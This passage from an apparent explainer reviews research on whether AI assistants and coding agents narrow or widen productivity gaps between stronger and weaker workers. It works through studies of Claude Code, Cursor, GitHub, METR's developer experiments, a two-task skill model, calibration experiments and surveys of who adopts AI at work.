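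Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to write that they're satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. So for people who understand their own problem, a coding agent may nearly close the gap between those who can program and those who can't. But an accountant who seeks out a coding agent is probably unusual among accountants, and may want a simpler program than an engineer would.

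These figures show how often novices and experts succeed with the agent, but not how much each group gains from it, because Anthropic had no comparison group working without it. Suppose novices would have succeeded 1 percent of the time on their own and experts 25 percent. The agent would then have added 14 percentage points for novices and 8 for experts, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 18, even though experts still succeeded twice as often. If novices would have succeeded 10 percent of the time alone and experts 15 percent, the agent would have widened the gap from 5 points to 18.

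The link between expertise and success may also be partly an artefact of the ratings. The same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could lower that rating. Experts may also be more likely to run tests or save code in ways that leave evidence of success. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used what a session produced. It also makes and sells Claude Code, and outsiders can't inspect the transcripts to check its conclusions.

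### Experienced programmers

Research on another company's coding tool also links experience to better use of agents. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied 1,000 organisations that use Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, developers with about 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. With older code-completion tools, less experienced developers accepted more. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before asking for code. But LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent were requests to write code.

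But acceptance is a poor measure of benefit. A developer might accept more code because their instructions were clear, or because they didn't check it closely. Designers in Sarkar's data accepted the agent's code 14 percent more often than engineers did, and they probably weren't better at judging code. Sarkar also found that weekly merges, in which developers add finished changes to a shared project, rose 39 percent after the agent became the default. That estimate comes from comparing 24 organisations with 8 others, and it doesn't show whether junior or senior staff produced the extra work.

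In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues measured the output of individual developers. They examined more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers to Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. To detect AI-written code, they trained a program on pairs of samples that did the same job, one written by a human and the other by a language model. They then checked whether each developer contributed more in the quarters when AI wrote more of their code.

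By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States, which raised output by an estimated 3.6 percent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent. Yet the gains came entirely from the experienced group. Early-career developers "showed no significant benefits", according to the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. Experienced developers also moved more readily into new areas of software.

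This contradicts the randomized company trials of GitHub Copilot, in which junior developers gained more than senior ones. In an earlier version of the GitHub study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their method isn't designed to establish cause and effect. For example, a developer might turn to AI because they have more work that quarter. The researchers also counted contributions, so they would miss the gain to a beginner who used AI to finish the same work in less time. Their data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so the finding mostly concerns assistants.

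The pattern on GitHub is different with agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools, and compared them with similar developers from a year earlier. The table groups developers by how active they were beforehand and shows what happened to their commits (saved sets of changes) after they started using agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code. The last column multiplies the first two, so it is approximate.

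| Developers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Increase with agent | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The ratio of commits by the most active developers to commits by the least active fell from about 52 to about 26, but the absolute gap grew from about 20 commits a week to 32.

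These figures don't show whether agents help skilled people more, because a developer who rarely posts code in public may be a beginner or a very good engineer whose work is private. More commits also don't necessarily mean more finished software. Across all developers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that these agents raised lines changed by 741 percent and commits by 109 percent, but software releases by only 20 percent. They think people became the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. If so, skill at reviewing and making those decisions could matter more as code becomes easier to write, but the researchers don't report the effect on releases separately for more and less active developers.

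### What slower experts can tell us about gaps

The best-known experiment on expert programmers found that AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which was run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

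METR tested only highly skilled developers, because earlier experiments had provided little evidence about them. Its result therefore doesn't show that AI helps novices and hinders experts, though some people cite it as evidence of that. Beginners working on the same projects, which averaged over a million lines of code and had strict rules for contributions, might have lost even more time with AI, or might have finished tasks they couldn't have done without it. METR would have needed to test both groups on similar tasks to find out whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between them.

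The result is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that people with more expertise succeed more often. METR measured how long experts took to do work they were already good at, while Anthropic measured how often people of different abilities got what they wanted from an agent. An expert could be slower with AI than without it and still succeed with it much more often than a novice.

METR's experiment shows that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. This is a problem for any study that asks people how much they gain. If experts and novices misjudge their gains by different amounts, a survey could show a widening gap where there is none, or miss a real one.

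METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18 percent less time, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Both margins of error include no change, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to join. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once and had trouble reporting how long each task took.

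The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI speeds up most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. The second experiment had no novices either, and its median participant had ten years' experience. It may not accurately reflect differences among experts, because the developers who use AI most heavily were among the least willing to work without it.

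## Why do the studies disagree, and will the pattern hold as AI improves?

Benzell and Myers list ten studies that tested whether AI helps stronger or weaker performers more. The gap narrowed in the seven studies of advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened in the three studies of investment analysis, entrepreneurship and university debating. The list doesn't include the disowned study of scientists. The tally gives small and large trials equal weight, so it doesn't mean that AI narrows gaps in 70 percent of jobs.

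In June 2025 *The Economist* attributed the disagreement between studies to task difficulty, with weaker performers gaining on simple tasks and stronger ones on complex tasks. Benzell and Myers argue that absolute skill level is the wrong thing to look at. In their model, the same tool can narrow the gap in one group of workers and widen it in another, even if both groups do the same job and have the same range of ability at each task.

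### A job made of two tasks

Most jobs combine several tasks. The simplest version of the model has two, which might be working out what is wrong with a customer's software and explaining the fix. A worker's output is

Y = √(skill 1 × skill 2)

Because the skills multiply, being bad at one task reduces the value of being good at the other. A brilliant diagnosis is worth little if the customer can't follow the explanation. Suppose AI can do one of the tasks. Workers hand that task over only if the AI is better at it than they are, and the AI's skill level then replaces theirs in the formula.

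Take a strong worker with skills of 4 and 8 and a weak worker with skills of 1 and 2. The strong worker is better at both tasks, so the *skill correlation* is positive, meaning that people who are better at one task in the job are also better at the other. The table shows what happens when AI can do task 1. (Some gaps look wrong by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| AI's level on task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
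|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until the AI passes level 4, only the weak worker has any use for it, so the weak worker catches up. Above level 4 both workers use it and are equally good at task 1. But the strong worker is still four times as good at task 2, and each improvement in the AI makes that advantage worth more. At level 9 the absolute gap is the same as it was without AI, and at level 16 it is larger.

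In this version of the model, the ratio gap falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, so Benzell and Myers's warning that inequality will eventually rise again applies only to the absolute gap.

The ratio can rise again in jobs where strength at one task can't make up for weakness at the other, which a more general version of their formula covers. In the most extreme case, output is only as good as the worse of the two tasks. The strong worker's output then starts at 4 and the weak worker's at 1. AI at level 4 on task 1 raises the weak worker's output to 2, which cuts the ratio from 4 to 2. AI at level 8 raises the strong worker's output to 8, but task 2 still limits the weak worker's to 2, so the ratio is 4 again.

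### People who are good at different things

Now suppose one worker has skills of 4 and 1, and the other has skills of 1 and 2. Each is better at a different task, so the skill correlation is negative. The first worker produces 2 and the second produces 1.41, a gap of 0.59.

If AI can do task 2 at level 2, only the first worker benefits, and the gap grows to 1.41. At level 4 both workers use it, and the gap grows to 2. The gap widens from the start because the AI makes up for the only weakness of the worker who was already ahead. If AI could do task 1 instead, the second worker would catch up when the AI reached level 2 and then take the lead.

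So the model's predictions depend on how skills are correlated in real jobs. In the research that Benzell and Myers review, the correlation between mathematical and verbal skill is about 0.7. Estimates range from 0.1 to 0.7 for cognitive and social skills, and from −0.4 to −0.6 for social and manual skills. They also examined the maths and verbal scores of 1,618 employed Americans on the SAT, a college entrance test. The overall correlation was 0.61. It was close to 0.8 in some fields, such as food preparation, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in others, such as legal services, but it was not negative in any field.

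This may be why most experiments have found narrowing. They mostly tested cognitive tasks, where people who are good at one tend to be good at others, and used AI that outperformed the weakest workers but not the strongest. Benzell and Myers call this idea speculative, and SAT scores are a crude stand-in for the tasks in a job. They also don't report how correlated skills were in any of the ten studies they tallied. The model shows that skill correlation could make results differ, but nobody has yet shown that it explains why these studies disagree.

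Hiring can also change how skills are correlated within a firm. Suppose a firm hires only people who produce about 4. Its workers might have skills of 2 and 8, 4 and 4, and 8 and 2 in two tasks. Within the firm, people who are better at one task are worse at the other, even if the two skills are positively correlated in the population. Benzell and Myers show that if firms sort workers perfectly by output, the correlation inside each firm is always negative. But everyone in such a firm produces the same amount, so there is no gap for AI to narrow. Real firms sort people imperfectly, and the correlation among their workers could be positive or negative. An experiment inside one company may therefore be a poor guide to how AI affects a whole occupation.

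### What happens as the AI gets better

If the model is right, we can't predict the effect of the next generation of AI from a study that finds narrowing with the current one. In the first example, a researcher who tested AI at level 4 would find that it narrowed the absolute gap. Another who tested it at level 16 on the same two people would find that it widened the gap, and both would be correct. In the 2026 version of their paper, Benzell and Myers report that in many of the cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves.

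*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) directly tested whether better models keep narrowing the gap. In the experiment, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated a text without help, then did five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators who had been slower than the median on the first text took 21.1 percent less time. Faster translators took 4.9 percent less, a gain small enough to be due to chance. So over this range, better models narrowed the gap in speed further.

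Luck on the first text can't explain this, because Merali compared translators randomly assigned to different models. But sorting people by speed puts slow, careful translators in the "low-skill" group. The largest model in the experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The result fits the early part of the two-task model, before AI overtakes the stronger workers, but it doesn't show whether the gap widens afterwards.

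The gap also depends on how many of a job's tasks AI improves at. In the first example, the absolute gap is 5.66 when AI is at level 16 on task 1 alone, but only 1.66 when it is at level 4 on both tasks, because the weak worker gets help with both and the strong worker needs none. At level 8 on both, the gap disappears. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress across tasks is the quickest route to equality. They add that the model reaches complete equality only because AI can do every task in it. In a real job, people would still differ in how well they did the tasks AI couldn't do.

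The model also assumes that people put a fixed amount of effort into each task, so nobody spends the time AI saves on one task on the other. Benzell and Myers expect that relaxing this assumption would move the turning points but not remove them.

### Do people know when AI is better than they are?

A more serious problem is the assumption that workers hand over a task exactly when the AI is better at it. If they did, nobody could lose by having access to AI, because anyone it couldn't help would ignore it. Yet the weaker business owners in Kenya, consultants given a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, and the best support workers at Taobao all did worse with AI. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the first two results suggest people have mistaken beliefs about the technology.

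Workers can mistakenly use AI too little or too much, and either mistake can change what happens to the gap. Suppose AI has reached level 4 on task 1 in the first example, but the weak worker, whose skill is 1, believes their own skill is 5. The weak worker ignores the AI, and the gap stays at 4.24. Now suppose the AI is only at level 1, but the strong worker overrates it and hands the task over. The strong worker's output drops from 5.66 to 2.83, which narrows the gap. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) contains a similar model, in which the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. Workers who believe it succeeds 70 percent of the time rely on it too much. Those who believe it succeeds 60 percent of the time do more by hand, so they avoid some bad advice but also miss some of the gains.

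Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much such mistakes matter. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told them the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

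The study measured each participant's ability and calibration on the photographs without AI. Ability was how often they were right. Calibration was how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy, so someone who was 75 percent sure on average and right 75 percent of the time was perfectly calibrated. People with low ability gained more from the AI, and those who were also well calibrated gained the most. Among people of equal ability, an increase of one standard deviation in calibration raised the gain by 20 percent.

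People who were bad at the task also tended to be worse at knowing how good they were. Caplin and colleagues estimate from their data that AI would have narrowed the gap by nearly twice as much if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, but they didn't test a way to improve calibration. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right. In many jobs people do find out, which may teach them when to trust the AI.

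Experts misjudge AI too. Caplin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions didn't improve their performance. If the radiologists had known when to defer to the AI, most of them should have done better.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data on 227 radiologists from this research. On average, AI raised the share of correct findings only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. The link with calibration loses statistical significance under two other measures of confidence, but the link with accuracy holds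 under both. This suggests that AI can help weaker experts more even when they have to judge its advice.

Another experiment by Merali suggests that a better model may do little to improve the quality of people's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. Expert graders marked the work out of 7. On analytical tasks that didn't require other software, people without AI averaged 3.52, while people using either the weakest or the strongest models reached about 4.3. Working alone, the weakest models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7. The strongest scored at least 5, and some scored above 6.

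A worker who knew the model was better would have handed in its answer, since a grade of 5 or more doubled the pay from $15 to $30. Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the best models' work towards their own level. But some may never have seen the model's best answer, because they asked for something different. Either way, the AI's level in the two-task formula should be the level a particular person can get out of it, which may rise much more slowly than the level it reaches alone.

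This ceiling didn't appear in the translation experiment, where grades rose with better models, by a quarter of a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in computing power. It may be easier for a translator to check a translation against the original than for a consultant to recognise an excellent business report.

### Who supplies the judgment?

A rival explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the tool or the user has to supply the judgment. Beginners gain most when the tool already has a good answer they can take, but people who know the subject gain most when the user must decide what to aim for and notice when the result is wrong. The online explainer *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) uses this distinction to reconcile the support-centre results with those for coding agents.

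Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, offer a formal version. They separate skill at carrying out an improvement from *opportunity judgment*, the ability to notice that something could be improved. A person works on a product design, say, until they can't see anything else to improve. If they spot another improvement with probability γ each time, and each one is worth M after subtracting the cost of the effort, the expected value of the whole process is

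V = M × γ / (1 − γ)

Suppose a strong designer spots the next improvement 80 percent of the time and a weak designer 50 percent of the time. On average, the strong designer will make four improvements before missing one, and the weak designer will make one. If the strong designer's improvements are worth 2 each and the weak designer's are worth 1, the totals are 8 and 1, a gap of 7. A tool that makes everyone's improvements worth 2 changes the totals to 8 and 2, a gap of 6. A better tool that makes them worth 3 gives totals of 12 and 3, a gap of 9. The ratio between the totals falls from 8 to 4 with the first tool and stays at 4 with the better one.

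The pattern is the same as in the two-task example because the mathematics is nearly the same. Output is again the product of two abilities, and AI evens out only one of them. So the judgment explanation can be seen as a special case of the two-task model, in which judgment is the task left to people. In the wider model, that task could equally be calming an angry customer or lifting a patient.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe *payoff judgment*, which is knowing what to do with a prediction. An accurate AI diagnosis doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the disease. They suggest that studies in which AI narrows gaps may reflect an early stage, when AI makes skill at carrying out work less valuable. Differences in judgment would matter more later, as they may already do with ordinary computers.

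The table compares the two explanations with results from earlier studies. It uses the looser version of the judgment explanation, in which people with poor judgment may follow bad advice.

| Result | Two-task model | Judgment explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Support centre: weaker staff gained most | Fits if skills go together | Fits, since the tool often had the answer |
| Kenya: weaker owners lost | Can explain a wider gap but not a loss | Fits, since owners had to choose among suggestions |
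| Consultants: AI users did worse on a problem beyond GPT-4 | Does not fit | Fits, since users had to spot the error |
| Taobao: the best workers did worse | Does not fit | Does not fit if switching between customers was the cause |
| Copilot trials: junior developers gained more | Fits if skills go together | Fits poorly, since developers had to judge the code |
| GitHub records: only experienced developers gained | Fits if people are good at different things | Fits |

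The judgment explanation works better for cases where using AI left people worse off. It works less well for programming, where developers used similar tools and had to make similar judgments, yet the studies found opposite results. The two-task model can fit both results only if the skill correlation differs between them. The results may differ simply because of the studies' methods, since only the Copilot trials were randomised.

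People can also easily decide after the fact that a task needed judgment. Most would probably have said beforehand that law and consulting depend on it, yet both are among the seven cases where the gap narrowed. One can reply that the experiments used only bounded pieces of those jobs, but then the explanation needs a way to rate tasks before anyone knows the results. Skill correlation has the advantage that researchers can measure it in advance by testing people on each task separately.

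The explanation also tends to depend on the assumption that strong performers have better judgment about AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses this assumption in a theoretical model, where skilled people check the AI's output while less skilled people rely on it too much, so the gap between them can grow. The photograph experiment partly supports the assumption, since people with low ability also tended to have less accurate beliefs about themselves. But some of them had accurate beliefs, and they gained the most.

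*Who the Agent Rewards* treats Anthropic's data on Claude Code as evidence that agents widen gaps, but those data have no comparison group. The distinction between assistants and agents also doesn't fit the results, because the weaker Kenyan owners fell behind while using an assistant.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives a different reason agents might favour experts. In its model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, because it offers them cheap help without competing for their work. It competes with the experts, whose job is to give advice. AI that can work independently mainly benefits the experts, who can use it for routine work and concentrate on hard problems.

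In this model, better AI doesn't simply increase the experts' advantage. Basic independent AI, which knows about as much as the people doing routine work, harms the least knowledgeable workers because it competes with them for work and the best experts stop helping them to support the AI instead. More advanced independent AI can solve the hard problems itself, so the least knowledgeable workers gain from its help, while some of their former advisers go back to routine work. These predictions are about earnings after firms have reorganised and people have changed roles, so experiments that keep everyone in the same job can't test them.

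## Who uses AI most when nobody hands it out?

Researchers assign AI at random in experiments, but elsewhere people decide for themselves whether to use it. Some pay for it, and some have employers who buy it for them and teach them how to use it. The resulting differences in use can be large enough that a tool that helps weaker performers most still widens the gap.

Suppose AI raises a weaker worker's daily output from 10 units to 15, and a stronger worker's from 20 to 24. If everyone uses it, the gap narrows. But if only 20 percent of weaker workers and 80 percent of stronger workers use it, weaker workers gain 1 unit on average and stronger workers gain 3.2, so the gap widens.

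| | Weaker workers' average | Stronger workers' average | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Everyone uses AI | 15 | 24 | 9 | 1.60 |
| 20% of weaker and 80% of stronger workers use AI | 11 | 23.2 | 12.2 | 2.11 |

With these numbers, the absolute gap widens if stronger workers are more than 1.25 times as likely as weaker ones to use the tool, and the ratio gap widens if they are more than 2.5 times as likely. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, more educated people were only 1.06 times as likely as less educated people to use the assistant, but differences in use are much larger in ordinary jobs.

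### A few workers report most of the time saved

For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults between June and August 2026. Of the 20,275 who had jobs, 55 percent did not use AI for work even once a month. Nine percent said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

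These are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong, as programmers' estimates were in METR's first experiment. Because the total depends so heavily on a few large answers, it is especially sensitive to exaggeration. The researchers also recruited respondents online rather than drawing a random sample. They weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but people who fill in online surveys may still use AI more than others.

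Reported time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54 percent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 19 percent in households earning under $50,000. The difference by education was about as large. The last row of the table uses the published figures to show the share of AI users who benefit, dividing the number who benefit by the number who use AI.

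| | Graduate degree | High school only |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least monthly | 74% | 30% |
| Use it and save at least an hour a week | 59% | 20% |
| Share of users who save at least an hour | about 80% | about 67% |

Most of the difference comes from how often each group uses AI. If high school graduates used it as often as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved at least an hour a week, about 49 percent of high school graduates would save that much time. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 10. That calculation is too optimistic, because many people who don't use AI have jobs in which it would save them little time. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent in hospitality and service work.

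Government surveys also find large differences by education. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 46 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16 percent of workers with a high school education or less. Among people who already used AI at work, 75 percent of those with a bachelor's degree and 59 percent of those with a high school education or less had used it in the previous week, a smaller difference.

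USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports June 2025 Census figures on AI use of any kind, at home or at work. The share of adults who said someone in their household had recently used AI rose from 40.2 percent in households earning under $25,000 to 76.7 percent in those earning $150,000 or more. It was 29.6 percent among adults who hadn't finished high school and 74.9 percent among those with a bachelor's degree.

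In the same Census survey, 53 percent of AI users in the highest income group said AI made them more productive, compared with 30 percent in the lowest (Bailey, 2026, *Who Benefits From AI?*). This gap in perceived benefit adds to the gap in use, but nobody measured the users' output.

### Differences between people in the same job

Education and income aren't the same as performance. A lawyer who uses AI and a cook who doesn't may both be excellent at their jobs. We need to compare people who do similar work to tell whether unequal use widens the gap between colleagues.

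Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, ran four national surveys of American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one occupation in six. For every task, at least 30 percent of the people who did it didn't use AI for it. So even where AI is plainly useful to some workers, many others doing the same task don't use it. AI companies' usage records can't show this because they don't cover people who don't use the product.

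Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes effort at first. Someone whose job has an obvious use for it, such as writing reports, learns on that task and then tries it on others. In their data, experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and people who did one task that suits AI well were more likely to use it for their other tasks. If this explanation is right, AI use will keep growing within occupations, but much of the early growth may come from existing users, which would widen the gap between them and colleagues who have never started.

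The clearest sign that people who were already ahead use AI more comes from Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) linked a 2023 survey of workers in 11 occupations to official pay records. Younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used ChatGPT, which should help to narrow gaps. But among people of similar age and experience, higher achievers were more likely to take it up, so users had earned slightly more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed. AI can't have caused that earlier difference. Pay is, however, an imperfect measure of performance.

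In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), more motivated workers were also more likely to use AI. Among those who used it, the link between motivation and the share of time saved was much less certain.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analyzed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, when 12 percent used generative AI for their jobs. Workers were more likely to use AI in occupations where it could help with more of the work, and this relationship was stronger among university graduates and people with a say in workplace decisions. It was weaker for women, so the gender gap was concentrated in jobs where AI could help with the most work.

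### When juniors use AI less but gain more

These surveys are much better at measuring who uses AI than who benefits from it. Microsoft has better data on its own engineers because it can see when they use a tool and what they produce.

In early 2026 the company gave engineers access to command-line coding agents, which take typed instructions and then write, edit and run code. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of these engineers until the end of April. Among engineers who were all free to use GitHub's Copilot CLI, those in the two most junior grades had 13 to 14 percent lower odds of trying it in any given week than mid-level engineers, while those one grade above mid-level had about 22 percent higher odds.

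Engineers who had been producing more code were also more likely to use the agent. The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes an engineer proposes adding to a project. Engineers who had created at least two per week before the rollout had 34 percent higher odds of trying the agent than those who had created none. Among engineers who tried it, the first group also had 31 percent higher odds of using it regularly over the next two weeks. Some of the engineers with no pull requests may have had other duties, so this isn't a pure comparison of strong and weak programmers.

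Junior engineers were somewhat less likely to try a coding agent but seem to have gained proportionally more when they used one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which an engineer used Copilot CLI or Claude Code with weeks in which the same engineer used neither. Mid-level engineers completed about 21 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. The percentage increase was larger for junior engineers and for senior managers.

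Some of the engineers had expected a different result. One told the researchers that the tools suited senior developers, who can break a job into pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as well. That engineer may still be right about quality, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure. The juniors who chose to use an agent may also have been unusually able or keen, and engineers may have used agents more in weeks when their work was easier. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

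Colleagues made a much bigger difference than seniority. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used it as when none had. The odds were 82 percent higher when the engineer's own manager had used it. Some of this could be because similar people work together, rather than because they copy one another. Either way, AI use will tend to cluster in particular teams.

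Weaker workers sometimes use AI more than stronger ones. Ni and colleagues found that the weakest fifth of support workers at Taobao used an AI assistant about twice as often as the strongest fifth. These workers didn't have to seek out the assistant or work out what to ask it.

### When juniors use AI more but fall behind

Academic research combines routine work, such as cleaning data, with choosing questions worth asking. Academics are also largely free to choose their own tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81 percent had used AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week.

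Use of agents was more unequal than use of AI in general. Among economists, 39 percent used agents regularly, compared with 4 percent of education researchers. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, and the difference remained among people in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely than others to use agents. But just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

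People who used agents had posted about 75 percent more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Productive people may have been the first to try agents, so the difference doesn't show that agents made them more productive, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way. Anthropic, which sells one of these agents, also recruited respondents by offering a study that gave free access to it, so the sample probably contains too many enthusiasts. The company is now running a randomised experiment that should give a better answer.

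A study of economists suggests that heavier AI use by juniors may not be enough to close the gap with their seniors. Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang combined publication records, signs of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) summarises their results. Where exposure to AI was greater, economists who had no research assistants came closer to the output of those who did, but juniors were further behind their seniors. Juniors used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, so Jiang and Wang conclude that seniors got more out of each use.

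Their explanation is that AI takes over some of the work of carrying out a project, which helps people who have no assistant to do it. Experience in choosing and framing projects then becomes more valuable, and senior economists have more of it. This resembles the argument that AI reduces differences in execution but leaves differences in judgment. But the evidence for an average effect of AI on the number of working papers is weak, and other things may have changed for senior and junior economists after ChatGPT appeared.

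It is also uncertain whether AI replaces research assistants. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) uses 56,585 records of economics papers to compare papers by the same economist. Papers that disclosed AI use credited more research assistants and were longer than those that didn't. Economists may be using both AI and assistants on their most ambitious projects. If so, those who can afford assistants might also be able to do more with AI.

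### What employers can change

Employers can greatly increase the number of workers who use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in the same 11 occupations in late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote AI chatbots, an estimated 41 percent of workers had used one for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and provided training, those figures were 93 percent and 28 percent. Where employers only encouraged use, 76 percent of workers had used a chatbot, compared with 69 percent where they only provided training and 57 percent where they only supplied a chatbot.

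If 93 percent of a workforce has tried a tool, the share who have tried it can differ by at most 14 percentage points between two equal halves of that workforce (100 percent and 86 percent). The halves could still differ a lot in daily use. Humlum and Vestergaard treat these comparisons as descriptive because employers didn't adopt their policies at random, but the pattern remained when they accounted for firm characteristics and the detailed tasks people did.

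More use did not bring higher pay, at least in the first two years after ChatGPT's launch. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent on earnings, and found no effect even among daily users who reported large gains in productivity.

Training may also help people get more out of AI once they use it. In the Northeastern survey, 83 percent of users with formal training from their employer said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of users without it. But firms may train the people whose jobs suit AI best. Bailey cites Google research in which one training session tripled daily AI use among women in Britain. That would narrow the gender gap if men's use rose by less, but Bailey doesn't report the change in men's use.

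Telling people that AI is useful seems to make much less difference. In an experiment reported in Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), showing workers experts' assessments of what ChatGPT could do in their job changed their beliefs about it but had little effect on whether they used it.

Forcing people to use AI raises the number of queries more than their usefulness. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that required its employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI tool and fined those who didn't. Many employees started using the tool, but some sent pointless queries to meet the target, often in a rush at the end of the month. When the firm lowered the target, total use fell, and the share of low-quality queries fell from 31 to 18 percent. Query counts under the original rule would have made AI use look more equal than it was.

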